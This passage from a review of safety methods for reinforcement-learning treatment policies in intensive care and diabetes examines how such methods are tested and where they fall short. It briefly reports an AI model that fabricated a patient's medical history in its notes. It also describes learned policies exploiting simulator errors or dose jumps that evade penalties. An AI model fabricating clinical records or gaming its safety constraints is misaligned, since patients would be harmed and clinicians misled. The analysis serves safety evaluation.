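The true improvement may be smaller than the table suggests, because the grading used the same rubric as the training reward. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that the automated grader was systematically biased in favour of the trained model. The simulator also doesn't model what a treatment does to the body, so a simulated patient wouldn't get worse if the model recommended ten times the right dose. The grader had to catch any harmful prescription by reading the plan.

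As a more independent check, doctors compared consultations by the two versions in 97 cases that clinicians had helped to design. The doctors did not know which version was which. They judged the trained model's management plan safer in 42% of cases and less safe in 3%, with no difference in the rest. In one case, a patient had symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that often comes before a stroke. The original model correctly advised emergency care but ended the consultation early and invented a medical history for its notes. The trained model asked about the patient's actual risk factors without much delay.

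The gain in safety was less clear in oncology, a specialty the training had not covered. In 300 cancer cases, the automated grader scored the trained model higher for safety and triage in 11% and the original model higher in 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

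## Training methods meant to avoid severe errors, and their test results

Developers have tried four main ways to reduce the risk of severe errors in a policy learned from records. They keep its choices close to the treatments clinicians gave, impose explicit safety limits, teach it which treatments to avoid, or have it learn the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the average.

### Staying close to the records

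*Batch-constrained Q-learning* comes from Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, who proposed it in the paper that named extrapolation error. It stops the program from using values for treatments that the records hardly contain. With a fixed list of treatments, it works like this:

1. Train a model on the records to estimate how often clinicians gave each treatment in each state.
2. In each state, allow only the treatments they gave often enough, for example at least 30% as often as their most common choice.
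3. Run Q-learning as usual, but take the maximum for the next state over the allowed treatments only.
4. In use, recommend the allowed treatment with the highest Q-number.

This rule would have prevented the error that Ji and colleagues found in their copy of the AI Clinician. In that state, clinicians had given the usual gentle treatment 161 times and the aggressive one six times, or 4% as often. The rule excludes the aggressive treatment even though all six patients who received it happened to survive.

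Some developers add a fixed limit on the dose. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* uses batch-constrained Q-learning to dose insulin in type 1 diabetes. It caps the infusion at 90 milliunits a minute (5.4 units an hour), the highest rate recorded among its six patients. The cap doesn't adjust for weight, so a rate that was safe for the patient who needed the most insulin could be dangerous for a small child.

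*Conservative Q-learning* doesn't exclude any treatment. It adds a penalty to the quantity that the program minimises in training, which Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, write in essentially this form:

loss = ½ × (mean squared error of the Q-numbers) + α × (mean Q under μ − mean Q under b)

Here b is the clinicians' actual mix of treatments in a state, and μ is a mix that favours the treatments with the highest Q-numbers. The penalty therefore lowers high Q-numbers for treatments that clinicians seldom gave and raises the Q-numbers of treatments they usually gave. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

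For a single state with a fixed μ, one can solve for the result exactly. If the data alone suggest a value y for a treatment, its Q-number becomes

Q = y − α × (μ/b − 1)

In Ji's example, the values estimated from the data are 100 for the aggressive treatment and about 84 for the usual one, on the scale from −100 to +100. Suppose μ gives each treatment a weight of one half and α is 2. The aggressive treatment makes up 3.6% of the records, so its Q-number falls by 2 × (0.5/0.036 − 1), or about 26 points, to 74. The usual treatment's Q-number rises by one point to 85, so the policy recommends the usual treatment.

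The calculation would be the same even if the aggressive treatment really did save everyone, because the penalty depends on how small a share of the time clinicians chose a treatment, not on how many patients received it. With a thousand times as many records, and 6,000 survivors out of 6,000, the aggressive treatment would still lose 26 points. A developer could choose a smaller α for the larger database, but the same α applies to every state, including those that still have little data.

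### When clinicians' habits are the problem

Fatemi and colleagues object that methods of this kind tie the policy to recorded behaviour that may be poor. The records that Nambiar's team studied, from 71,863 patients with type 2 diabetes in Singapore, are a good example. At each of 1.3 million visits, the doctor could leave the drugs unchanged, adjust the doses or start one of ten kinds of drug. Doctors made no change at 51% of the visits where the patient's long-term glucose measure was above target. Some of those decisions were probably sensible, but others may reflect short appointments or lack of expertise. A policy that stays close to these records will also tend to leave treatment unchanged.

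To fix this, the team changed how often each treatment appears in the training data. In the strongest version, they drew the same number of records for every treatment, repeating records of rare treatments and discarding many records of common ones. Each record was a complete step (state, treatment, result and next state), so the sampling changed how often a treatment appeared but not its recorded effects. The table compares the results with those of a double deep Q-network, a standard method with no conservative penalty. The estimated value comes from weighted importance sampling.

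| Policy | Agreed with the doctors | Estimated value | Intensified treatment when glucose was above target | Broke the rule against starting sulphonylureas after age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | −6.7 | 40% | 1.9% |
| Double deep Q-network | 1.5% | −3.1 | 98% | 6.9% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 62.5% | 3.7 | 38% | 1.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning, heaviest resampling | 41.3% | 5.7 | 76% | 6.9% |

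Conservative Q-learning was much closer to normal practice than the standard method and broke this safety rule less often than the doctors did. Resampling made it intensify treatment twice as often, but also made it break the rule five times as often, the same rate as the method with no conservative penalty. The penalty is supposed to prevent these errors, because sulphonylureas can cause severe low blood sugar, especially in older people.

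This trade-off is hard to avoid because resampling makes a treatment more common in the training data without adding any patients who received it. The rarest option accounted for 0.01% of visits, or roughly 130 in the whole registry, and the heaviest resampling made it up to 776 times as frequent. The program then treats those few results as much more reliable than they are. On sepsis records, the same resampling raised the estimated value only from 0.175 to 0.210, on a scale from −1 to +1. With three training runs and standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.035, this increase could easily be due to chance.

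*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses generative models to create artificial patient records for treatments that are under-represented in the data. The information about a treatment's effects still comes from the few real patients who received it. If only six real patients received an aggressive dose and all survived by luck, most of the artificial patients given that dose will probably survive too.

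### Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning

Conservative Q-learning restricts treatments but not the patient states they lead to. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that a series of ordinary treatments can still bring a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover. For example, a litre of fluid in four hours may be common, but few patients in the records will have received a litre every four hours for three days.

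A method presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference has two kinds of constraint. The first uses a classifier, called a *guardian*, to keep the whole course of treatment within the data. The second sets limits on oxygen saturation and urine output.

1. For each recorded pair of state and treatment, estimate how densely other recorded pairs surround it.
2. Choose a density threshold that leaves only a small, fixed share of the recorded pairs below it. Any pair below the threshold counts as outside the data.
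3. Build a simulated ward in which a patient's next state comes from the most similar cases in the records.
4. Train a policy in this ward to maximise the reward, which is higher when a standard score of organ failure is lower.
5. During training, keep three expected totals under fixed limits: time spent outside the data, time with oxygen saturation below 92%, and time with urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

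In a test on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, the program without the guardian matched clinicians' decisions 0.004% of the time and scored 76 times as high as clinicians on a measure of abrupt changes in fluid dose. With the guardian, it matched 55% of decisions and changed doses about as smoothly as clinicians did. Tumay, Sun and colleagues have since used a guardian in a policy for taking patients off temporary heart pumps (*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, 2026).

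Yan and colleagues also estimated that their policy would cut mortality from 6.3% to 1.4%. A 78% reduction from adjusting only fluids and vasopressors is not believable without much better evidence. A nearest-neighbour model simulated patients during training, and a model of the same type simulated the courses of illness for the evaluation. If the training model overestimates a treatment's benefit because doctors gave it to healthier patients, the policy can learn to exploit the error, and the evaluation will repeat it.

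The choice of inputs is even more worrying. The team kept the ten changing measurements that were correlated with the organ-failure score, plus age, sex and whether the patient had been readmitted. Blood pressure isn't among them, so the policy sets the dose of vasopressors, which doctors give to raise blood pressure, without using the patient's blood pressure. Two patients with mean pressures of 50 and 85 would get the same dose if their other measurements matched.

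The two medical limits can also conflict with good care. In their 2019 reply, the AI Clinician's developers warned that doctors sometimes harm patients by giving more and more fluid to improve urine output. A limit on low urine output pushes the policy toward the same mistake. The oxygen limit may counteract this once fluid builds up in the lungs, but a ventilator can keep saturation above 92% for some time while the lungs get worse.

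All of these limits apply to averages over patients, so a policy can meet them while harming a small group of patients throughout their stay. For example, suppose the limit is an average of one four-hour block of low oxygen per patient. If the policy leaves 0.5% of patients short of oxygen for all 18 blocks of their stay, this adds only 0.005 × 18 = 0.09 blocks to the average.

Yan's team proves that any policy satisfying the constraints will probably stay within the data. But the published formula for how many records this requires seems to give far too low a number. With a margin of 0.01 between the proof's two thresholds, 16 records would be enough by this formula for 99% confidence in the boundary of a 15-dimensional region. The experiments also used a simpler classifier than the one in the proof. A policy that stays within the data can still be unsafe, because the data include treatments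 that harmed patients.

### Filtering recommendations at the time of use

A *run-time filter* checks each recommendation just before a clinician sees it. In its simplest form, it removes every forbidden treatment and recommends the remaining one with the highest Q-number. Nambiar and colleagues did this with four rules for diabetes, including the one on sulphonylureas, so the filtered policy could not break them. Such a filter is easy to inspect, and it blocks forbidden treatments even if the learned Q-numbers are badly wrong.

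Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combined a filter with training under four constraints, which they based on the 2021 sepsis guidelines. During training, the program is penalized for each violation, and the penalty adjusts to push violations towards a set limit. During use, the filter checks each treatment against the guidelines.

They tested the method on ICU-Sepsis, the simulated ward described earlier. Training with a penalty for violations gave the lowest violation rate of any method they compared, but that rate was still 22.9%. A policy trained this way will still choose a violation whenever the expected benefit is larger than the penalty. The filter reduced the rate to 0.41% by changing about 21% of the policy's decisions.

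If the remaining 0.41% violation rate is per decision and violations are independent, about 7% of patients with 18 decisions would still experience at least one violation. The trained policy's survival rate was 78.4%. Random treatment achieves 78% in the simulator's default setting, so this result is little evidence of how well the policy treats sepsis.

Filtering so many decisions can also make Q-numbers misleading, because they are calculated as if the policy will be free to make its own choices later. Suppose a policy withholds norepinephrine now because its Q-numbers are based on giving a very large dose in four hours, and the filter then blocks that dose. The patient gets neither the early treatment nor the late one, although each decision complied with the rules. Developers can reduce this risk by also applying the filter during training, so that the maximum in the Q-learning target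 runs only over permitted treatments and the learned Q-numbers account for the filter.

### Learning which treatments to avoid

Fatemi and colleagues call a patient's state a *medical dead-end* if the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their method estimates how likely each treatment is to lead to such a state, and limits how often a policy may choose it:

If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability at least λ, the policy must choose it with probability at most 1 − λ.

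A treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end, for example, may be chosen at most 20% of the time. To apply the rule without a list of dead-ends, the team trains a Q-function with a special reward, −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discount. The negative of this Q-number, −Q_D, is then the lowest probability of death that is possible after the treatment, assuming the best care from then on. The team proves that a policy satisfies the rule if

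π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a in state s.

As a safety standard, this rule is both too weak and too strict. If one treatment is harmless and another leads to a dead-end half the time, the rule permits a policy that chooses between them with equal probability, which sends a quarter of patients to a dead-end. But a policy that always gives the same treatment in the same state chooses it with probability 1, so the rule forbids such a policy from using any treatment with even a small risk of a dead-end, and every treatment for a patient in septic shock may carry such a risk.

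In practice, the team uses warning thresholds instead. A second network estimates the chance of recovery, and a treatment gets a red flag if its estimated risk of death is at least 25% and its estimated chance of recovery is at most 75%. A state gets a red flag if the median estimates across all 25 treatments meet the same thresholds. Yellow flags use thresholds of 15% for death and 85% for recovery.

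The networks were trained on MIMIC-III records and tested on 2,660 patients who had survived sepsis and 282 who had died. At the red threshold, they flagged as harmful more than 12% of the treatments given to the dying patients 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Red flags lasted more than eight hours in 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of those who survived.

The early warnings are less certain than the low false-positive rates suggest, because there were over nine times as many survivors as deaths. According to the paper, 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If both rates apply to the whole test group, the warnings flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived, so about four in ten of the patients flagged as beyond recovery survived.

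It is also unclear whether the flagged treatments caused the deaths. Estimated values fell sharply four to eight hours before the first flag, at about the time doses of fluid and vasopressor rose. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline. But doctors also raise doses because a patient is deteriorating, and the four-hour blocks in these records can reverse the apparent order of a measurement and the response to it.

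Some dead-ends may reflect decisions to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues counted a patient's last record as death even when staff had disconnected life support or the patient had asked for treatment to end. If doctors usually withdrew care from patients in a certain state, nearly all of those patients died, and the network will learn that the state is hopeless. A hospital that withdrew care because of a red flag would then produce more deaths that seemed to confirm the flag. Fatemi and colleagues say no one should ever use the method by itself to exclude patients from treatment.

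The networks also tend to make treatments look safer than they are. The team used a standard learning method without a conservative penalty, and noted that such methods often overestimate values, which here means overestimating safety. As a result, the system issues fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers.

### Learning the whole spread of outcomes

An ordinary Q-number is the average of all the outcomes that might follow a treatment. *Distributional* reinforcement learning estimates how likely each of those outcomes is. It replaces the Q-number with a random quantity Z(s, a), the total reward that one patient might receive:

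Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γ Z(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for this step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next treatment. A common design, the implicit quantile network, takes a percentage as an extra input and returns the corresponding point in the distribution. Given 5%, for example, it estimates the total reward that only the worst 5% of cases fall below. A developer can then use these estimates to calculate conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes.

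*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) added a conservative penalty to the search for dead-ends and flagged treatments by their conditional value at risk instead of their average. On 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, the new method gave warnings ten hours earlier on average than the original method. A more pessimistic estimate crosses a threshold sooner for everyone, including patients who recover, so earlier warnings alone do not show that a method is better. The new method also better distinguished patients who recovered from those who did not. The area under its ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the original method.

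The team then tested each change separately. The original method with only the conservative penalty added scored 0.77, as did the distributional version without the penalty. Learning the whole distribution as well as using the penalty scored just 0.02 higher than using the penalty alone.

A perfect estimate of the distribution would have added nothing in this task. The only outcomes are death and survival, so the average determines the whole distribution. A treatment with a 4% risk of death has an average of −0.04 and a conditional value at risk of −0.4 over the worst 10% of cases. At a 6% risk, the figures are −0.06 and −0.6, so both measures rank the two treatments in the same order. The small improvement must therefore come from something else, perhaps more accurate training.

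### GLUCOSE: insulin after heart surgery

Blood glucose has many possible levels, so distributional learning should be more useful for insulin. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a model that combines distributional learning with conservative Q-learning. It recommends an hourly insulin dose for the first day after heart surgery, based on more than 70 facts about the patient. The team trained it on 5,228 patients from one Boston hospital and tested it on another 920 from the same hospital and 649 from other hospitals.

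The reward for each hour is 0.2 if glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL. It falls to −1 as glucose drops to 70 or rises to 220, and stays at −1 beyond those points. A further penalty of 0.001 times the square of the dose discourages large doses, and no dose can exceed 10 units an hour.

This reward treats a glucose of 30 the same as a glucose of 220. A level of 220 is usually a modest problem after heart surgery, but 30 can cause seizures, coma and death. Suppose a small dose leaves every patient at 190, where the reward is −0.1, and a larger dose brings 97% of them into the target range but drops the other 3% to 30. Ignoring the dose penalty, the larger dose has the higher average:

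0.97 × 0.2 + 0.03 × (−1) = 0.164

A program that chooses by average reward will give the larger dose, even if it has learned the whole distribution perfectly. Choosing by the worst 3% of outcomes would avoid this, because the larger dose would score −1 and the smaller dose −0.1. Desman and colleagues argue that their approach helps with rare but critical events such as low glucose, but they don't describe a rule for choosing doses by their worst outcomes. Even with such a rule, the program couldn't distinguish a dose that sometimes leads to a glucose level of 30 from one that leads to 220 equally often.

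GLUCOSE's reported average results are fairly good. Using fitted Q-evaluation, the team estimated an average return of 0.0 for GLUCOSE on the Boston test patients, compared with −1.29 for their clinicians. At the other hospitals, the estimates were −0.63 for GLUCOSE and −1.02 for the clinicians, so its advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. One likely reason is that the team chose, from 200 trained models, the one that did best on the Boston test patients, so the Boston result partly reflects luck. This selection didn't affect the result from the other hospitals, although the team had to leave out 4,838 patients there because their drug doses were unclear.

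Desman and colleagues also had clinicians review GLUCOSE's recommendations for 20 patients, which most studies of this kind don't do. Two endocrinologists wrote their own hourly doses after seeing each patient's full record, including how glucose had responded. The model, which had no access to later data, came closer to their doses than the treating clinicians had, with an average difference of 0.90 units versus 1.97 for the Boston patients and 1.90 versus 2.24 for the others. Two intensive-care doctors, who didn't know which doses came from the model, rated its doses as safe as or safer than those of eight clinicians.

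This is good evidence that GLUCOSE usually gives sensible doses, but 20 patients are too few to rule out rare errors. Even if the reviewers had found no dangerous doses, the true rate could be as high as 14% of patients at 95% confidence. The cap helps only with the largest doses. Clinicians exceeded 10 units an hour in 2.3% of doses, and a smaller dose can be dangerous for a patient whose glucose is already falling.

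### Tests on the same records, and harms nobody listed

Most of these results come from the same kinds of records that trained the policies, so the tests share the records' gaps and biases. Wanjari proposed lowering the reward for recorded treatments that are far from their nearest neighbours in the data. On sepsis records, this raised agreement with clinicians in the last steps of treatment from 75% to 86%. But those steps include the final decisions for patients who died, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better care. The other evidence of improvement was that the policy's Q-values, its estimates of future reward, were slightly higher for its own choices than for the clinicians'. This measure is even less independent because it comes from the policy being tested.

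In the simulator studies described earlier, where the true results were known, conservative Q-learning did well when trained on very large randomised trials or unprocessed records, but badly when the records were grouped into four-hour blocks. A conservative penalty can protect against gaps in the data, but if the records misrepresent what clinicians did, the penalty keeps the policy close to those inaccurate records.

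Explicit limits don't depend on the records in the same way, but they cover only the harms that somebody thought to include. For example, the reward in GLUCOSE doesn't account for a lethal fall in potassium, and the search for dead-ends leaves out lasting injuries in patients who survive.

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) proposes inferring the limits from clinicians' behaviour instead of relying on a complete list. For example, if clinicians never raise a vasopressor dose abruptly, the program can treat abrupt increases as forbidden. This could capture precautions that doctors take without writing them down. But clinicians may also avoid a treatment only because it is unfamiliar or expensive, and their records often look the same as when they avoid one because it is dangerous. Someone has to ask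 them which reason applies.

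## Hazard tests written by experts, and clinicians' responses to unsafe advice

Clinicians can also say in advance which decisions would be dangerous. Safety engineers call this *hazard analysis*. Experts list the situations that could lead to harm, trace the possible causes of each, and set requirements meant to prevent the harm. Testers can then count how often a policy chooses one of the listed decisions without having to estimate who would have survived, which is the hardest part of evaluating a policy from records. But the count covers only the dangers the experts thought of, and it depends on how well they defined them.

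### Turning hazards into requirements

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, analysed a policy that recommends vasopressor doses to doctors. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant did the analysis together. They used a technique named SHARD, a descendant of one from the chemical industry, in which analysts apply a fixed set of guidewords to each step of a process. For giving vasopressors, the guidewords led to six hazards:

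- *Omission:* the patient gets no vasopressor.
- *Commission:* the patient gets a vasopressor without needing one.
- *Incorrect:* the patient gets the wrong drug, the wrong dose, or a sudden change of dose.
- *Late:* the vasopressor is delayed.

Experts can call a decision unsafe only where they agree on the medical question. The team skipped the remaining guideword, *early*, because researchers are still studying whether earlier vasopressors help. Their analysis therefore can't be used to judge a policy like OVISS, whose main effect is to start a drug sooner.

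The team then worked backwards from each hazard through the workflow. They found 19 possible causes of a sudden change of dose, including a kinked line, a nurse's arithmetic error, another patient's test results and a badly chosen reward. Another is that the policy recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's advice. The team used the causes inside the model to derive requirements for its inputs, reward, training and data. The main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice".

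Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a general procedure for this kind of work. AMLAS has six stages:

1. *Scoping.* Start from the safety requirements for the whole system, including how much risk is acceptable, and decide which of them the learned model must meet.
2. *Requirements.* Translate these into measurable limits on the model's output, such as how often it may recommend a sudden change of dose.
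3. *Data.* Specify what the data must contain, and prepare separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. *Learning.* Train the model and test it internally.
5. *Verification.* Test the finished model against the requirements, using the data kept back for this purpose.
6. *Deployment.* Connect the model to the rest of the system and test them together.

At each stage the developers write down an argument and the evidence for it. Together these form a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe for a particular use and setting. If the model fails a requirement, the developers return to an earlier stage.

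The second stage matters most for rare errors. Hawkins and colleagues note that machine-learning developers often leave requirements implicit in the data, expecting the model to learn them from examples. They consider this a serious problem for rare events. If clinicians never give a lethal dose, the data contain no examples of one, so someone has to write the requirement down. AMLAS also requires developers to specify robustness, meaning good performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, for example when a sensor fails. It doesn't set the acceptable level of risk, which has to come from regulators, existing standards or people who know the setting.

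Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known right answers. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement learning because a policy's individual decisions often have no known right answer, and testers have to judge whole sequences of them. They also replaced the fixed datasets with plans for training and testing in a simulator. Medical policies learned from old records still need to meet the original data requirements.

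Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal at least 60% of the time, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on at most 10% of trips. A verification team, separate from the developers, ran 500 trials with random starting positions. The vehicle reached the goal 60.8% of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. In another 250 trials, which the team started close to the obstacle, it reached the goal only 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so it failed two of the three requirements. The shortfall in arrivals could be chance, but the increase in time in unsafe zones is large. Even the first 500 trials didn't show that the vehicle met the 20-step limit, because an average of 15.5 can include many trips well above 20.

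### Sudden jumps in vasopressor dose

Sudden dose changes are a real hazard for learned policies. The body removes half of a dose of the vasopressor norepinephrine within seconds or minutes, so a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. Clinicians therefore change the dose gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a learned policy would do the same. The researchers trained a deep Q-network on MIMIC-III with five vasopressor levels, whose median doses were 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. They counted the test patients whose dose would go from zero to the highest level, or back, in a single step.

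| Policy | Patients with at least one such jump (of 2,160) | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 7.16 |
| Learned policy | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 170 (7.9%) | 8.07 |

The learned policy had the highest estimated value and would have caused jumps in 13 times as many patients as the clinicians did. To fix this, the team made two changes. They gave the network an extra input, the change from the previous vasopressor dose, and they added a penalty to the quantity that it minimises in training:

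penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. These changes cut the number of patients with a jump by 77.5%. They also removed about three-quarters of the estimated gain over clinicians, which fell from 3.74 to 0.91. Avoiding jumps may have a real cost, but it seems more likely that much of the original gain was an overestimate, since few patients in the records had been treated so abruptly.

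The fix still allows a jump from the lowest dose above zero to the highest level. That change is 0.786 − 0.04 = 0.746, just under the limit of 0.75, so the formula doesn't penalise it and the test doesn't count it. A policy could pass by giving a tiny dose for one step and the highest dose in the next, which is hardly safer for the patient.

It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed, because the team reported results only for the penalty and the extra input together. Neural networks learn through very small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the penalty. But the recommended dose is one of five fixed levels, so a very small adjustment usually leaves it unchanged, and the penalty as published gives the network no direction to follow. The extra input may therefore explain most of the improvement.

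The test may be too harsh in one respect, because steps in sepsis models usually last four hours and a nurse could raise the dose gradually within that time. Still, the modified policy made jumps in three times as many patients as clinicians did, and the 2021 analysis treated the requirement to stay close to clinician practice as met. The requirement did not define "close" numerically, so almost any improvement could have satisfied it.

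### Four dangerous scenarios for the AI Clinician

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* describes a test of the AI Clinician that used parts of AMLAS. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the safety engineer Yan Jia had identified a hazard in the system's design, the lack of hard-coded rules to stop it from making obviously dangerous decisions. Clinicians on the team then defined four scenarios covering extreme underdosing and overdosing of fluids and vasopressors. They searched 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III for patients in each scenario.

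| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Data points with this condition | Clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
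| D | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid. The team describes scenario C as a subset of A, so adding the rows would count some decisions twice.

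Clinicians made at least one of the four unsafe decisions at 21,489 data points, or 2.2% of the total. The original AI Clinician did so at 20,079. It did better than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, while the difference in C was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, which they chose by trial and error. The retrained version made unsafe decisions at 18,929 data points, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

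This is some evidence that the model is safer than recorded practice, at least for these hazards, but a safety engineer would probably care more about the remaining errors. The team defined four decisions as obviously dangerous and trained the model with a penalty for choosing them, but the resulting version still chose one of them at 1.9% of data points. The penalty eliminated only 1,150 of the original model's 20,079 unsafe decisions. These counts come from the training data, so the rate for new patients could be higher.

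One likely reason is that the AI Clinician gives the same dose to everyone in a state, and a state can contain patients with quite different blood pressures. The paper doesn't examine this explanation, which assumes that the retrained model kept the original design. Suppose one patient in ten in some state has a pressure below 55. Withholding treatment from the whole state then incurs the 30-point penalty in only a tenth of cases, which lowers its Q-number by 3 points. On the scale from −100 to +100, that equals 1.5 percentage points of survival. If withholding treatment appears to raise survival by 2 percentage points across the state in the records, the policy will still withhold it, even from the patients with dangerously low pressure.

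A run-time filter like the one Zhang and Mi tested could check each patient's actual blood pressure and block the decision every time. This would have been closer to what the hazard analysis called for, since Jia had pointed to the lack of hard-coded rules.

The team also concluded that the penalties barely reduced performance. They estimated a value of 90 for the retrained policy, 99.5 for the original and 0 for clinicians. If these figures use the AI Clinician's original scale, 99.5 means that about one patient in 400 dies and 0 means that half do. Neither death rate is believable for this population, so the estimates are weak evidence of how much the penalties reduced performance.

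The four scenarios also miss some dangerous decisions. In the case that Ji and colleagues examined, their copy of the AI Clinician recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and a moderate dose of vasopressor for a woman being treated for too much fluid. The hazard test would have passed this advice, because the fluid rate of 212 mL an hour was under scenario D's limit of 240 and the vasopressor dose was too low for scenario B. The team itself suggests adding other hazards, such as rapid infusions for patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

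### Whether the labels are right

Clinicians left patients with very low blood pressure almost untreated more than half the time, but many of these decisions may have been reasonable. The team used a second model to examine which patients this happened to. In scenario A, they tended to have less organ failure, lower lactate and no sedation, so doctors may have chosen to tolerate low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well.

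Some of the other patients were probably dying, as the team acknowledges that some end-of-life patients remained after it tried to exclude anyone whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. Leaving such a patient's blood pressure alone may be good care. In scenario B, doctors sometimes deliberately raise blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage to keep blood flowing through arteries in spasm. The thresholds are also uncertain, since Habli and colleagues point out that a single blood-pressure target doesn't suit every patient with sepsis.

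These doubts could reverse the comparison with clinicians. Clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, 15,630 (73%) of them in scenario A, and the original model made 1,410 fewer overall. That advantage would disappear if clinicians had good reasons for one in eleven of their scenario A decisions counted as unsafe, and the model would have treated those patients. For the retrained model, the figure is about one in six. In such cases, the test would count the model's choice as safe even if it meant giving aggressive treatment to a patient who had asked for it to stop.

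Even if some labels were wrong, the model's other errors would still count. It has no access to the doctor's reasons, so when it withholds treatment from a patient with a pressure of 50, it may be copying a decision that was right for a different patient. Scenario D is probably the clearest, because a patient who has accumulated over 10 litres of fluid rarely needs more at the maximum rate. Doctors still gave fluid at that rate in over a third of these cases, and more often when urine output was low. The AI Clinician's developers had already criticised this habit in 2019.

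Reading the notes of a random sample of flagged patients would show how many labels were wrong. Another approach, which avoids judging the clinicians, is to change measurements in patients' records and see how the recommended dose changes. Ren and Liao (2026) did this in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. One of the two policies they tested reduced the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate usually means that the patient is getting worse. They use the term *toxic mimicry* for policies that copy harmful patterns from the records, such as the withdrawal of treatment when a patient moves to comfort care. Standard evaluation doesn't detect this, because it gives high scores to policies that accurately copy doctors' decisions. The altered records can be unrealistic, since lactate seldom rises while everything else stays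 the same, but a dose that moves in the wrong direction is still a good reason to investigate.

### Would a doctor stop a dangerous dose?

Developers often respond to concerns about such errors by pointing out that a doctor makes the final decision. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this safeguard with 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, played by a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart. A researcher acted as the nurse.

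For each patient, the physician first chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed advice that supposedly came from an AI system, and the physician could change the doses or ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would intervene if a machine were about to carry out the advice. The advice was safe in 152 of the 228 trials and unsafe in the other 76.

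Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%), so about 13 of the 76 would have gone ahead. The paper's abstract reports 92% because it includes cases where the physician asked for senior help. Counting these cases is reasonable if the senior doctor would have rejected the advice, but the experiment didn't test this. Physicians had also asked for help in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, so some of the later requests weren't prompted by spotting an error.

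Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. This may be harmless when the doctor's own plan is just as good, but it makes human review a poor filter when unsafe advice is rare. If 2% of recommendations were unsafe, roughly the rate in the hazard test, doctors reviewing 1,000 recommendations would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. Only about one in 18 of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe. A doctor who learns that most of these interventions were unnecessary might intervene less.

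Stopping the advice is not the only thing that matters, because it can also influence the dose that the doctor gives instead. The team measured this as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

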